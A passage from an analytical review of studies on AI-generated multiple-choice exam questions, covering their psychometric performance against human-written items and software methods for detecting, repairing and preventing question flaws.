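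Flaws can make an item easier or harder, so the number of flaws in an item is almost uncorrelated with its difficulty (−0.04). Items with more flaws were slightly worse at separating strong students from weak ones (a correlation of −0.17). This correlation was −0.28 in physical science, and there was no detectable link in mathematics. For another set of questions, *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education* reports that option length was only weakly linked to how well items separated strong and weak students, and did not predict it once other factors were included.

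Schmucker and Moore found that items labelled as having more than one correct answer were easier than any others, with a difficulty 0.72 lower. They suggest that this flaw gives students a cue, but a second correct answer should make an item harder, since some students will choose it and lose marks. The labels are probably wrong. The software found this flaw in 14% of the CK-12 questions but in none of the 1,230 in Moore's three sets, and Moore and Diana report that the software is poor at detecting it.

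Moore instead measured response time and found that items with confusing wording took students 14% longer to answer in the medical exam (about 12 seconds per item), 19% longer in the database course and 29% longer in primary mathematics, after adjusting for the length of the stem and options and the number of options. Neither clues nor complex formats had a significant effect on time. Moore had expected clues to make students faster, but students who use a clue may still read every option, or the software may be flagging patterns that students don't notice.

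Extra time matters most in a timed exam, where working out a badly worded question leaves less time for the others. It is less clear whether confusing wording directly lowers scores. In the medical exam, slower items tended to be harder, but items with confusing wording were no harder overall. Only 30 of the 653 items had confusing wording, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Whether a repair would help

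These studies compare different questions, not flawed and repaired versions of the same question. If teachers mostly use "All of the above" in quick recall questions on easy topics, those questions would be easier than average even if the option itself had no effect. Moore and Diana list other possible explanations, including how much reading a question requires and flaws that tend to occur alongside the one being measured.

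A proper test of a repair would randomly assign students to the flawed or repaired version of a question and include some other questions that both groups answer. Moore and Diana warn against aiming for easier or faster questions, since removing a clue may make a question both harder and better.

Teachers in medical education revised exam questions by correcting flaws, replacing distractors that students ignored and making the questions more demanding. The revised questions separated strong and weak students better, while a control group of questions did not change significantly. But the teachers made all three changes together, so any of them could explain the improvement.

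Revising a question to fix its flaws can also add new ones. In a test that Moore and Diana describe, Balepur and colleagues gave three LLMs a list of the flaws in each of a set of TruthfulQA questions and had them revise the questions. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, depending on the model. However, software that compared the versions found at least one new flaw in 56–68% of the revised questions.

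## How generated questions perform when students answer them

Reviewers can judge a question against a checklist before anyone answers it, but only students' answers show whether it distinguishes those who know the subject from those who don't. Most studies of generated questions don't collect these answers.

Kıyak, Kaya and Emekli (2026), in *Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education*, reviewed 71 studies from 24 countries, with a search that ran to February 2026. They counted how many studies offered each of the five kinds of evidence that testing specialists use to judge validity:

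- Content, such as whether the questions are accurate and relevant: all 71
- Relations to other variables, such as scores on another exam: 40
- Response process, or how people understand and answer the questions: 35
- Internal structure, which includes discrimination and reliability: 31
- Consequences of using the questions: 25

The median difficulty index was 0.67, so about two thirds of test-takers answered a typical item correctly. Median discrimination was 0.28, above the common minimum of 0.2, and reliability ranged from 0.51 to 0.81. These numbers look acceptable, but they mostly describe items that had already passed some kind of review, and they don't show whether a teacher would have written better ones. Error rates ranged from under 1% to 45%, and most of the studies tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that LLMs are useful for drafting, but the evidence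 does not yet support using them unsupervised in exams that count towards a grade.

Direct comparisons with human-written questions are much rarer. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* searched the literature up to November 2024 and included 15 studies. Eight gave the generated questions to students, and only five compared them with questions written by people.

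### Where generated questions did worse

*Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli, 2026) compared 25 questions from Microsoft Copilot with 25 written by a consultant paediatrician. In March 2024, Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4, generated 120 questions on common paediatric topics for fourth-year medical students, without writing guidelines or reference material. An examiner picked 25 that were accurate, relevant and spread across topics, and changed only the spelling, the grammar and the order of the options. The paediatrician's questions had no formal peer review. In October, 159 students at two Australian universities took all 50 questions in random order, with one minute for each.

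The generated items had an average discrimination of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the human-written ones. Of the 25 generated items, 14 (56%) fell below 0.20. The share for human-written items is 26% in the paper's text but 6 out of 25 (24%) in its table.

The gap in discrimination was widest among the worst items. The five best generated items averaged 0.44 and the five best human-written ones 0.49, whereas the five worst averaged −0.07 and 0.11. Three generated items had negative discrimination. The generated distractors were also weaker, since 47% of them each attracted fewer than 5% of students, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. The two sets still had almost the same reliability (0.76 and 0.77), so the reliability of a whole test may not reveal several bad questions.

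*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested questions generated with a newer model and a better prompt. For each of 30 topics, educators wrote one question and ChatGPT-5.1 wrote another, using the same sample question and writing guide. The researchers then edited every generated question for clinical accuracy, fit with local guidelines, and wording. Between January and April 2026, 73 doctors in Singapore who were preparing for a national family medicine exam answered all 60 questions without knowing which were generated.

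Doctors averaged 19.1 out of 30 on the generated questions and 21.1 on the educators' questions, so the generated ones were not too easy. But the generated questions separated strong doctors from weak ones less well. The average point-biserial correlation between a question and the score on the remaining questions was 0.09 for the generated set and 0.18 for the educators'. Six generated questions had a negative correlation, compared with three of the educators'. The difference in averages had a p value of 0.04, which missed the 0.025 threshold the researchers had set because they were running two tests.

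Reliability was 0.38 for the generated set and 0.60 for the educators' set. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliability would change if a test were k times as long, with more questions of the same quality:

new reliability = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the current reliability. Using this formula, Sze and colleagues estimate that a test would need 116 generated questions to reach a reliability of 0.70, compared with 48 questions written by educators. The estimate is rough because one bad question can greatly affect the reliability of a short test. Removing a single ethics question raised the generated set's reliability from 0.38 to 0.45.

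The problem seems to have been in the options. In 17 of the 30 generated questions, at least three of the four distractors each drew fewer than 5% of doctors, leaving at most two plausible options. The same was true of 13 of the educators' questions. And 14 of the generated questions, compared with 9 of the educators', had a distractor that stronger doctors were more likely than weaker ones to choose, which often means that the distractor is defensible. Neither difference was statistically significant.

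Doctors rated the two sets about equally for clarity, relevance and difficulty, so their ratings would not have identified the weaker set. Sze and colleagues argue that difficulty is not evidence of quality, since ambiguity or an obscure topic can make a question hard.

*Human Expertise Outperforms Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education Assessments* also favours human writers, but its evidence is weaker than its reported p-value suggests. Nine of 25 generated items had a discrimination index below 0.2, compared with five of 25 human-written ones. The paper reports a significant difference in discrimination (p = 0.008), but that figure matches a test run on the percentages, as if each set had 100 items. With the real counts, p is about 0.4, so chance could easily explain the difference.

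A meta-analysis by Shabbir and colleagues, whose Ukrainian title means "The quality of single-best-answer test items generated by AI and by humans", combined four comparisons from medical education, including the Hong Kong emergency medicine exam. Generated questions were easier, and human-written ones discriminated better by about 0.7 standard deviations. The gap in discrimination varied a lot. In a physiology course in India, average discrimination was 0.18 for GPT-4o's questions and 0.33 for the teachers', whereas in Hong Kong the gap was only 0.04.

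### Where there was no clear difference

Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, put generated questions into a regular exam taken by 157 medical students at the University of Würzburg. They had further trained a GPT model on the department's lecture slides, past exam questions and publications, and on the national learning objectives. They call the model GPT-4 in one place and GPT-3.5 in another. The model wrote 15 questions and senior faculty wrote 15.

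Average discrimination was poor for both sets of questions, at 0.08 for the model's and 0.09 for the faculty's. The researchers excluded one faculty question because its discrimination was −0.22, but they kept three generated questions with slightly negative values. Including the excluded question lowers the faculty average to about 0.07.

One reason is that the exam was easy. Nine of the 14 remaining faculty questions and six of the 15 generated ones were answered correctly by more than 90% of students. If 95% of a class gets an item right, its discrimination index can't be higher than 0.19, even if every student who got it wrong is in the bottom 27%. An exam that checks whether students have learned the essentials may reasonably include many such items, but they make it hard to detect differences between question writers.

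*Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* (Ahmed, Kerr and O'Malley, 2025) reports on 220 questions that GPT-4 generated in January 2024. The researchers gave it a summary of UK guidelines for medical questions and one learning outcome at a time. Teachers at the University of St Andrews found 49 questions usable as written and 103 usable after small changes, and rejected the other 68 (31%). Some of the rejected questions were false or confusing, and others covered material that students had not yet learned. The researchers then put 50 of the approved questions and 50 human-written ones into two practice exams, which 142 students took.

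Average discrimination was 0.24 for the generated questions and 0.28 for the human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.175). By a rough calculation from the p value, the results are compatible with generated questions being anywhere from 0.10 worse to 0.02 better. A gap of 0.10 would be as large as the one in the paediatrics exam, so Ahmed and colleagues go too far in concluding that checked AI questions perform no differently from human ones.

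The generated set also had fewer of the best questions, which the averages don't show. Similar numbers in each set had a discrimination above 0.2 (32 generated and 33 human-written). But only 12 generated questions were above 0.3, the standard the school would normally require for exams that count, compared with 24 human-written ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that big only about once in 80 comparisons.

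Among these medical studies, the best evidence that generated questions are as good as human-written ones comes from Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) at the University of Cologne. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* compares 24 questions from GPT-4o with 24 from human writers on the same topics in radiology, radiation oncology and nuclear medicine. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Experts rejected GPT-4o's drafts on two topics, asked it for new ones, and corrected or removed a few factual errors. The 128 test-takers (82 medical students and 46 doctors) could not tell which questions came from GPT-4o.

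Average discrimination was 0.29 for the generated questions and 0.27 for the human-written ones. Both figures are partly raised by testing doctors and students together, since it is easier to tell a doctor from a student than one student from another. Among the students alone, the averages were 0.20 and 0.18. Four experts who rated the questions for suitability and teaching quality hardly agreed, which is a reason not to rely on one expert's opinion of a question.

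Results on difficulty are also mixed. In most of these comparisons, the generated questions were somewhat easier. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, for example, found them significantly easier but no different in discrimination. But *Can students identify AI?*, a study at Saarland University in Germany, found generated questions, if anything, harder than ones from the national licensing exam. A typical generated question had a difficulty index of 0.76, compared with 0.93 for a typical licensing question, where a lower index means a harder question.

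### A field study in 91 college classes

All of these comparisons are from medicine, and the largest, in Hong Kong, had 100 generated items. Isley and colleagues ran a much larger study in US colleges in spring 2025, mostly in science, technology and mathematics. Of the 182 classes that took part, they excluded 30 that had received hand-made pilot exams and others where few students responded or the course didn't suit an exam, leaving 91 classes and 1,686 students.

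The researchers made the exams with the loop already described, in which o3-mini wrote questions from each course's materials, judged them twice and kept the ten it rated hardest. Their prompt asked for questions that:

- take several steps of reasoning but need no calculator or paper
- have distractors that reflect common misconceptions
- cover a concept that no earlier question had covered
- would give the average student a score of about 50%

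The prompt started with five questions from a 2012 practice exam for AP Statistics, a college-level course that US students take in high school. As the loop ran, the software added up to five accepted and five rejected questions to the prompt, so it changed the instructions for later questions but did not revise the rejected ones. If fewer than ten questions passed the final check, the model wrote another 20.

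In 71 classes, 1,208 students took an exam made this way. The 478 students in the other 20 classes, all in statistics, answered ten questions from the AP practice exam. Neither students nor instructors knew where the questions came from. All the students had taken the preliminary reasoning test at the start of the semester.

| | AI-generated exams | AP Statistics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were correct | 60% | 39% |
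| Average difficulty on the IRT scale (higher is harder) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination on the IRT scale | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Items with high or very high discrimination | 36% | 21% |
| Peak reliability of a ten-question exam | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Ability level where reliability peaks | −0.51 | 0.32 |

The gap in difficulty is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap in discrimination could be, because its plausible range runs from 0.09 in favour of the AP questions to 0.25 in favour of the generated ones.

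The reliability figures are peak values, averaged over the exams, for students at the ability level each exam measures best. For an average student, reliability works out at 0.77 for the generated exams and 0.71 for the AP questions. The generated exams were more precise for students up to about 0.75 standard deviations above average. Above that level the AP questions were more precise, so the generated exams were weakest at telling the best students apart.

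### How fair the comparison was

Isley and colleagues did not assign classes at random. All the statistics classes got AP questions and all the classes in other subjects got generated ones, so differences between the two sets of questions could reflect the subject as well as the source. The researchers used an early reasoning test to adjust for differences in ability, but their method assumes that ability stayed the same all semester. If students in one group learned more, their questions would look easier than they were.

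Another problem is that the single measure of ability combines general quantitative reasoning with knowledge of a particular course. A question therefore gets a high discrimination value if students who reason well tend to answer it correctly, which is not quite the same as testing what the course taught.

The benchmark was also fairly easy to match. It consisted of 24 questions from one public practice exam, limited to those that worked without figures or tables, and an LLM chose ten for each class. The selection favoured hard questions, and students got only 39% right. When questions are that hard, more of the correct answers are lucky guesses, which weak students make about as often as strong ones. The statistical model has no term for guessing, so this lowers the estimated discrimination and may explain some of the generated exams' small advantage. Isley and colleagues say the AP questions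 probably don't match what an expert would have written for each course.

The generated questions also had far fewer answers. On average, about 17 students took each generated exam, or a few more where several sections of a course shared one, whereas each AP question had roughly 200 answers. To cope with small numbers, the researchers used a method that pulls estimates towards the overall average, more strongly for items with less data. Estimates for the generated items would therefore bunch together even if some were very good and others useless. This probably partly explains why none of the generated items had low discrimination, while two of the 24 AP questions did. It also means that the study could easily have missed a few questions with wrong keys.

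Finally, the students saw only questions that had passed two rounds of filtering. Isley and colleagues chose the hardest ten because the generated questions had seemed too easy in informal checks, but even these were easier than intended. A model's ranking of difficulty may not match students' experience. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) notes that students sometimes score lower on generated questions that experts had rated highly. Discrimination is even harder to predict because it depends on how the answers of strong and weak students differ. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) found that models were poor at judging discrimination in reading tests.

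The study is good evidence that a careful process can produce usable ten-question tests for many subjects. It is much weaker evidence that the questions are as good as an expert's, and it does not apply to questions a teacher gets from a single request. Even a careful process may not match human writers. *Looks good on paper*, a 2026 preprint, reports that exams from a multi-step workflow called PREPARE looked valid but performed worse statistically than human-written ones.

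### Why the results disagree

The table compares the five medical studies that reported averages for both sets. The discrimination figures can be compared only within a row, because the studies used different indices and kinds of test-taker.

| Study | Model | What people did to the generated items | Items (AI/human) | Test-takers | Discrimination (AI/human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues | Copilot (GPT-4) | Picked 25 of 120 for accuracy and topic | 25/25 | 159 | 0.19/0.29 |
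| Sze and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.1 | Edited all 30 | 30/30 | 73 | 0.09/0.18 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | GPT-4 | Rejected 31%, made small changes to 47% | 50/50 | 142 | 0.24/0.28 |
| Hölzing and colleagues | GPT model with extra training | Had a specialist review every item | 15/14 | 157 | 0.08/0.09 |
| Linde and colleagues | GPT-4o | Replaced unsuitable drafts and corrected errors | 24/24 | 128 | 0.29/0.27 |

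The age of the model doesn't explain the pattern. ChatGPT-5.1 is the newest of the five, but its questions discriminated only half as well as the educators', while the older GPT-4o matched the experts in Cologne. The studies differ in almost everything else, so newer models don't necessarily write worse questions, but using a newer model doesn't guarantee good ones.

How people filtered the questions probably matters more. At St Andrews and in Cologne, reviewers threw out unsuitable drafts, and in the US study the software did. In Singapore, the researchers asked for one question per topic and edited the result. Editing can fix a wrong dose or an unclear sentence, but if the idea behind a question yields only one tempting distractor, starting again may be better. Knight and colleagues had plenty of drafts, but they chose among them by topic and accuracy, not by how well the options worked.

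The quality of the human questions matters just as much. The Würzburg faculty's questions averaged 0.09, which was easy to match. In the paediatrics exam, one experienced writer wrote the human questions without peer review, so a full exam committee's questions might have beaten Copilot's by more.

Chance also strongly affects the results because the studies are small. Discrimination typically has a standard deviation of about 0.15 across items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 between two sets of items, a study would need about 140 items in each set, and none of these five had more than 50. The estimate for each item is also uncertain. With 73 test-takers, an item whose true point-biserial is 0.18 will come out negative about 6% of the time. So one study can easily find a significant gap where another finds none, even if the generated questions were equally good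 in both.

The results are more consistent in direction than in significance. Human-written questions had the higher average in four of the five studies in the table and in all four that Shabbir and colleagues pooled. Ahmed and colleagues' study is in both groups. The gap ranges from almost nothing to 0.15. The results suggest that generated questions that have passed a review are usually somewhat worse than expert-written ones at separating strong students from weak ones, and that careful selection can make the difference very small.

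### What students' answers can't show

Even perfect statistics would not show that a question is factually correct, because they depend only on which option each student chose. A question with a factual error can look sound if the whole class was taught the same outdated fact. The same could happen after accurate teaching if many students revise with the chatbot that wrote the test, because they may have learned its errors.

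False statements outside the options are just as hard to detect. Reviewers at St Andrews rejected a question that asked for the most appropriate first treatment for type 2 diabetes "according to UK medicine legislation". The options were five diabetes drugs, and a student who knew the subject would choose metformin. The question might well have had good statistics, even though no UK law specifies which drug to try first. False explanations don't affect the statistics either, because students read them only after answering.

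A question can also separate students for the wrong reason. Isley and colleagues published one of their generated exams, for a course on programming languages. One question asks which design for a virtual machine (software that runs programs) best supports "lazy evaluation and dynamic dispatch". Only one of the four options mentions dynamic dispatch, and it is the longest, so someone who has never taken the course could guess the answer. If students who reason well are better at spotting such clues, the question will have good discrimination without measuring much knowledge of programming languages.

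Item statistics also don't measure how well a test covers a course, so ten questions on the first three weeks could all discriminate well and still make a poor final exam.

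## Checking generated questions with software

Unlike item statistics, software can check a question before any student sees it. Some programs answer the question again and compare the result with the answer key, while others look for flaws in the wording or rewrite the question. Developers also try to prevent errors by limiting what the model can write.

### Answering the question again

The simplest check on an answer key is to give a model the stem and options without the key and see which option it picks. If its answer differs from the key, either the model or the key is wrong, and a person can find out which. The generator that Isley and colleagues built for US college classes ended with a check like this. The checking model should not see the marked answer or its explanation, because Arvin found that models tend to agree with suggested answers.

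Gérard and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter version on exam questions in clinical pharmacology, the study of how drugs work in patients. They flagged a question as possibly ambiguous when two models agreed on an answer other than the one marked correct. Moore and Diana report the rates for 87 questions. The counts in the table are reconstructed from those rates and are the only whole numbers that fit them.

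| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective questions | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Sound questions | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 11 | 76 | 87 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of defective questions that the check catches, here 6 out of 17, or 35%. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are actually defective, here 6 out of 11, or 55%. On average, 11 questions picked at random would include about two defective ones, so the flags are a good guide to which questions to review first. But 11 of the 76 unflagged questions (14%) were also defective, compared with 20% of the whole set, so passing the check is only weak evidence that a question is sound.

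Precision also depends on how common defects are. Suppose the same check runs on 1,000 questions, of which 20 are defective. It would catch about seven of those and wrongly flag about 70 sound ones, so only one flag in 11 would be right. A check that seems useful when many questions are defective can therefore waste a lot of a reviewer's time when few are.

Requiring two models to agree before flagging a question should produce very few false alarms if they make different mistakes. Two models that each miss 15% of four-option questions, with independent errors spread evenly over the three distractors, would agree on the same wrong answer less than 1% of the time. In Gérard's study, the two models agreed on the same wrong answer for 5 of the 70 sound questions, or 7%. Unless they missed far more than 15% of questions, they probably tended to choose the same distractors. This tendency would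 also let some wrong keys go undetected, since a model that makes the same mistake as the question writer will agree with the key.

In *Ambiguity Detection in Medical Exams via Large Language Models* (2026), Lombardi, Destere and colleagues gave 264 emergency and intensive care questions from a French medical school to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. They flag a question as ambiguous only if at least two models give different wrong answers. They reason that models agreeing on a wrong answer may share a misconception, whereas different wrong answers suggest that the question can be read in several ways.

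The two rules suit different faults. If a key is wrong, models that know the subject will all choose the correct answer, so Gérard's rule will flag the question and Lombardi and colleagues' rule won't. But Lombardi and colleagues separately flag questions on which all four models score badly. An ambiguous question may split the models, in which case Gérard's rule won't flag it.

Their ambiguity flag marked at least 171 of the 264 questions (65%), so it doesn't save a reviewer much reading. One likely reason for the high rate is that many of the questions allow several correct options, which gives the models many ways to be partly wrong.

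### Looking for flaws in the wording

Flaw detectors read the question, the options and the key, and compare them with a checklist. The best documented is SAQUET, the Scalable Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit, which Steven Moore and colleagues published in 2024 and which Moore later used to count flaws in existing exams. It covers the usual 19 flaws in three ways:

- Text rules look for visible patterns, such as "none of the above" or a key that is longer than the other options.
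- Language processing compares words across the question, for example to find a word from the stem that only the key repeats.
- For some flaws, an LLM then judges whether a suspicious pattern, such as the word "always", is really a fault.

Moore and colleagues tested SAQUET on 271 questions from five subjects that experts had already labelled for 19 possible flaws, a total of 5,149 yes-or-no decisions. SAQUET matched the experts' labels on 94.13% of them. The experts had marked a flaw in only 356 of the decisions, and Moore and Diana calculate that a detector that never flagged a flaw would be right on the other 4,793, or 93.09%. SAQUET's advantage over such a detector is about one percentage point, or 54 decisions.

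A better measure is F1, which ignores the easy cases where nobody saw a flaw:

F1 = 2 × hits/(2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a detector that never flags anything gets 0. The pharmacology check scores 12/28, or 0.43. SAQUET scored between 0.59 and 0.67, depending on the subject. Together with the accuracy figure, those scores imply that SAQUET found between 61% and 86% of the flaws and that slightly more than half of its flags were right. The average question had 1.3 real flaws and received 0.6 to 0.9 false flags.

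Performance varies much more by type of flaw. The table lists some of the 19 types, with the range of F1 scores for each across the five subjects.

| Flaw | Questions with it, out of 271 | Method | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank in the middle of the stem | 6 | Text rule | 1.00 |
| "None of the above" | 13 | Text rule | 0.91–1.00 |
| Longest option is correct | 59 | Text rule | 0.60–1.00 |
| Key repeats words from the stem | 13 | Language processing | 0.53–1.00 |
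| Implausible distractors | 31 | Language processing | 0.00–0.86 |
| Ambiguous wording | 40 | Language processing | 0.00–0.58 |
| More than one correct answer | 12 | Language processing and LLM | 0.00–0.46 |

The software is most reliable on flaws that a teacher could spot at a glance, which is still useful for someone with 500 questions to check. It is worst at detecting a second correct answer, the flaw in this list that most directly causes knowledgeable students to lose marks. Six of the 19 flaws appeared in fewer than ten questions each, so one more hit or miss could change their scores a lot.

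Newer LLMs aren't clearly better at finding flaws. BenchMarker, the tool that also searches for online copies of questions, asks an LLM about each flaw separately, with a definition and six examples in every prompt. Balepur and colleagues compared several LLMs with SAQUET on two sets of human labels. On questions from AI benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.66 and SAQUET 0.40. On real university exams, which SAQUET's developers had used to tune it, Gemini had 0.39 and SAQUET 0.52. Neither was more accurate on those exams than a detector that never flags anything. A school that wants to use such a tool would need to test it on its own questions.

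Software is also poor at judging whether a question belongs in the course. Aydin and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs review 85 internal medicine questions. Moore and Diana report that Claude and Gemini agreed almost perfectly with experts about negative wording. Agreement on how well the questions matched the learning objectives was only 0.12 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Flags can also help predict which questions will be too easy. In one screening test on the CK-12 science and mathematics questions, 80% of the questions the software predicted would be easy were easy, but it missed more than half of the easy ones. The flags came from software that makes mistakes, so better detectors might improve the predictions.

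### A model reviewing its own questions

Many teachers will simply ask the chatbot to check its work. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a study of dental questions, in which GPT-4 both generated and refined questions. Two experts found 44 flaws in 43 defective questions, and GPT-4 detected 12 of them, according to Moore and Diana:

| Flaw | Found by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Duplicate question | 7 of 7 |
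| Flawed distractors | 3 of 8 |
| Wrong or missing answer | 1 of 6 |
| Off topic | 1 of 23 |

GPT-4 can find duplicates by comparing two texts, but it found 5 of the 37 other flaws (14%). It missed nearly all the off-topic questions, perhaps because a model that has just classified a question as on topic has no new information that would lead to a different result. Only six of the flaws were wrong or missing answers, so the detection rate for those is very uncertain. The test included no sound questions, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would wrongly flag one. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

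Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues put much more effort into checking in *VeriMath* (2026), a system that writes questions for Vietnam's final-year school mathematics exam. A model writes a question in the style of real exam questions, then solves it and checks the answer under a prompt that casts it as a strict mathematics teacher. The question has to pass three checks in a row. If it fails one, the model revises it using the error report and the count restarts, with at most three revisions.

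In one example, a question asked for the point where a curve's slope is −3, and the answer key was 0.5. The check calculated that the answer was 4 or −4. The model changed the key to −4, but the next check rejected the question because 4 was also correct. The model then added the condition that x is negative, and the question passed.

With each of two small open models, 47 of 50 requests (94%) led to a question that passed the software checks. Teachers then reviewed the questions with completed records, 44 from one model and 39 from the other, without knowing which model had written them. They accepted about 57% from the first and 56% from the second. They judged about 94% to 95% mathematically correct, but a question also had to match the syllabus, the requested level and the style of an exam. Most rejections were due to these other requirements. Of the 32 faults the teachers marked, 14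 were invalid problem statements and only two were wrong answers.

The 94% to 95% figure is probably slightly too high, because one of the published examples has two correct answers. It asks for the plane through a given point and a given line. The answer key gives 5x − 2y − 3z = 0, but the distractor −5x + 2y + 3z = 0 is the same equation multiplied by −1, so it describes the same plane. Two teachers rated the question mathematically correct, although they rejected it for its presentation. A program that simplifies equations would catch this error, and Nguyen and colleagues list such checks as future work.

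If the model detects a particular error half the time, three checks will catch it 88% of the time. An error that it never detects will pass all three, however strict the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues did not run the system without the checks, so their results don't show how much the checks improved the questions.

*Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning* (2026) describes a system that writes science and mathematics questions in stages and checks each stage with rules and LLMs. The paper reports that this cut factual, mathematical and reasoning errors, along with unsolvable questions, by more than 90% compared with ordinary generation. Despite the title, some errors remain. If 10% of questions were wrong before, a 90% cut would leave 1% wrong.

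### Repairing questions automatically

When a detector finds a flaw, it can pass it to a model to fix. Firoozi and colleagues (2025) combined six rules with GPT-4o, which revised the questions and then checked the answer keys. Experts reviewed the results for 20 macroeconomics questions. Moore and Diana report that 17 questions had no flaws after revision and 18 had acceptable language, but only 14 still tested what the question's author had intended. So between 11 and 14 of the 20 had no flaws and still tested what the author intended.

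The six questions whose content changed are the most worrying. A teacher comparing a clumsy original with a smooth revision may not notice that the content has changed. The flaw detector will not detect the change either, because it checks the new version only against the rules for wording.

Whether a revision counts as an improvement also depends on who judges it. Iembo and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT review health science questions and compared 36 originals with their revised versions. Ten outside evaluators found no significant difference overall, but four of the study's own authors, who had first agreed on how to apply the criteria, preferred the revisions. Düsterbeck and colleagues (2026) used 30 German biochemistry questions to test software that learned which revision steps to apply and in what order. Experts preferred its question stems to those produced by a fixed sequence of steps,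 but they did not prefer its answer options, which are flawed in many generated questions.

Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a large Qwen model repair questions from TruthfulQA, and only 26% to 32% of the revised questions had no flaws. Claude produced the most questions without flaws, but it also introduced new flaws most often.

Some of those new flaws may be false alarms from BenchMarker, the tool that counted them. If each of its 19 checks independently flagged 4% of flawless questions, 54% of flawless questions would receive at least one flag. The models also revised each question only once, from a single prompt. Running BenchMarker again after each revision might improve the results, but the models would then be revising questions to satisfy a detector that is often wrong.

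### Writing from a supplied source

Preventing errors may be easier than finding them. The most common way to prevent them is grounding, which means having the model write from a supplied source instead of from memory. If the source is too long for the prompt, software first searches it for the relevant passages and adds only those, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Among the studies here, the clearest comparison of models with and without source material tested how well they answer questions, not how well they write them. In the visual data analysis course, lecture slides helped the two large models and hurt the two small ones. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for educational AI, reports that a small model with a supplied source outperformed models 10 to 15 times its size without one, but the test used only five questions.

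Faria, Moin and colleagues tested question writing in *TeachMateGPT* (2026), a system for eighth-grade science teachers in Bangladesh. It divides the national textbook into chapters, lessons and smaller passages, and keeps the links between them so that a search can also find related passages. If the passages don't cover enough of the requested topic, the system doesn't write the question. An LLM then compares each question with the passages and marks doubtful questions for the teacher.

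Ordinary retrieval scored 0.68 on faithfulness, or how far the passages support the statements in the output, and the full system scored 0.96. Without the final comparison, the system scored 0.79, which is odd because that step labels questions without changing them. The scores may leave out the questions it marked. Three teachers rated the full system's questions at 4.8 out of 5 for overall usefulness and those from ordinary retrieval at 2.0.

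All the versions used the textbook, so the experiment shows that better retrieval helps, but not how much the textbook itself helps. Faria and colleagues also checked the facts in 15 of the multiple-choice questions and found no made-up facts. With a sample that small, the true share of questions containing made-up facts could still be as high as 18%.

Faithfulness is also a poor measure of multiple-choice questions. A good distractor is false, so the textbook shouldn't support it. If it does, the distractor may be a second correct answer. An answer key can also be faithful to a textbook that is wrong or out of date.

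The system refused 12.5% of test requests. When it searched only by meaning, without also matching exact words, it refused 31.3%, probably because it missed passages with the right scientific terms. Faria and colleagues did not measure how many refusals were justified.

The way software organises a source can matter too. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes by Using Wiki LLM* (2026) compared a model's answers to questions about a course when it used ordinary retrieval and when it could browse a set of linked wiki pages. According to an LLM judge, 81% of answers with ordinary retrieval and 98% with the wiki contained only claims from the supplied text, though the researchers had tested the judge on only four examples.

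Showing the source lets a teacher check a question faster, but a link to the right page doesn't prove that the model interpreted it correctly. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) treats the citation and the interpretation as separate checks, because an answer can cite the right textbook passage and still get its conditions wrong. For example, a question might cite a passage that says a drug is the first choice for adults without kidney disease, but mark that drug as the correct answer for a patient who has kidney disease.

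### Approved templates

The templates of older question generators limit the output far more than a source does. A template can include a formula for each distractor as well as for the key. Here is a template for a nursing course:

A child weighs w kilograms and needs d milligrams of a drug per kilogram. The liquid contains c milligrams per millilitre. How many millilitres should the child receive?

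The key is d × w/c, where d is the dose, w is the child's weight and c is the concentration. Each distractor comes from a likely mistake. Ignoring the concentration gives d × w, ignoring the weight gives d/c, and ignoring the dose gives w/c. For a 20 kg child, a dose of 5 mg/kg and a concentration of 10 mg/ml, the key is 10 ml and the distractors are 100, 0.5 and 2 ml. With three doses, three concentrations and 26 weights, the template gives 234 questions.

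A teacher who checks this one template has checked the arithmetic of all 234 questions, but a mistake in the template appears in all of them. The teacher also has to exclude some values. If the concentration is 1 mg/ml, for example, the wrong option calculated by ignoring the concentration equals the correct answer, so the question has two identical correct options.

Templates produce a narrow range of questions, and they suit calculations much better than questions about topics like the causes of a war. An LLM could draft the templates, since a person would then need to check 20 templates instead of thousands of questions.

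### A loop between a generator and a judge

Chen, Lin and colleagues combine many of these methods in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), which describes a system that writes English language questions for US schools. It works in a loop:

1. A model drafts a question for a given grade, curriculum standard and difficulty, and has to link each distractor to a specific misconception.
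2. In the same conversation, a new prompt tells the model to act as a hostile reviewer, try to break the question and correct it.
3. A separate commercial LLM product scores the question on more than 100 criteria. The question passes if its overall score, which its weakest area limits, is above 0.85.
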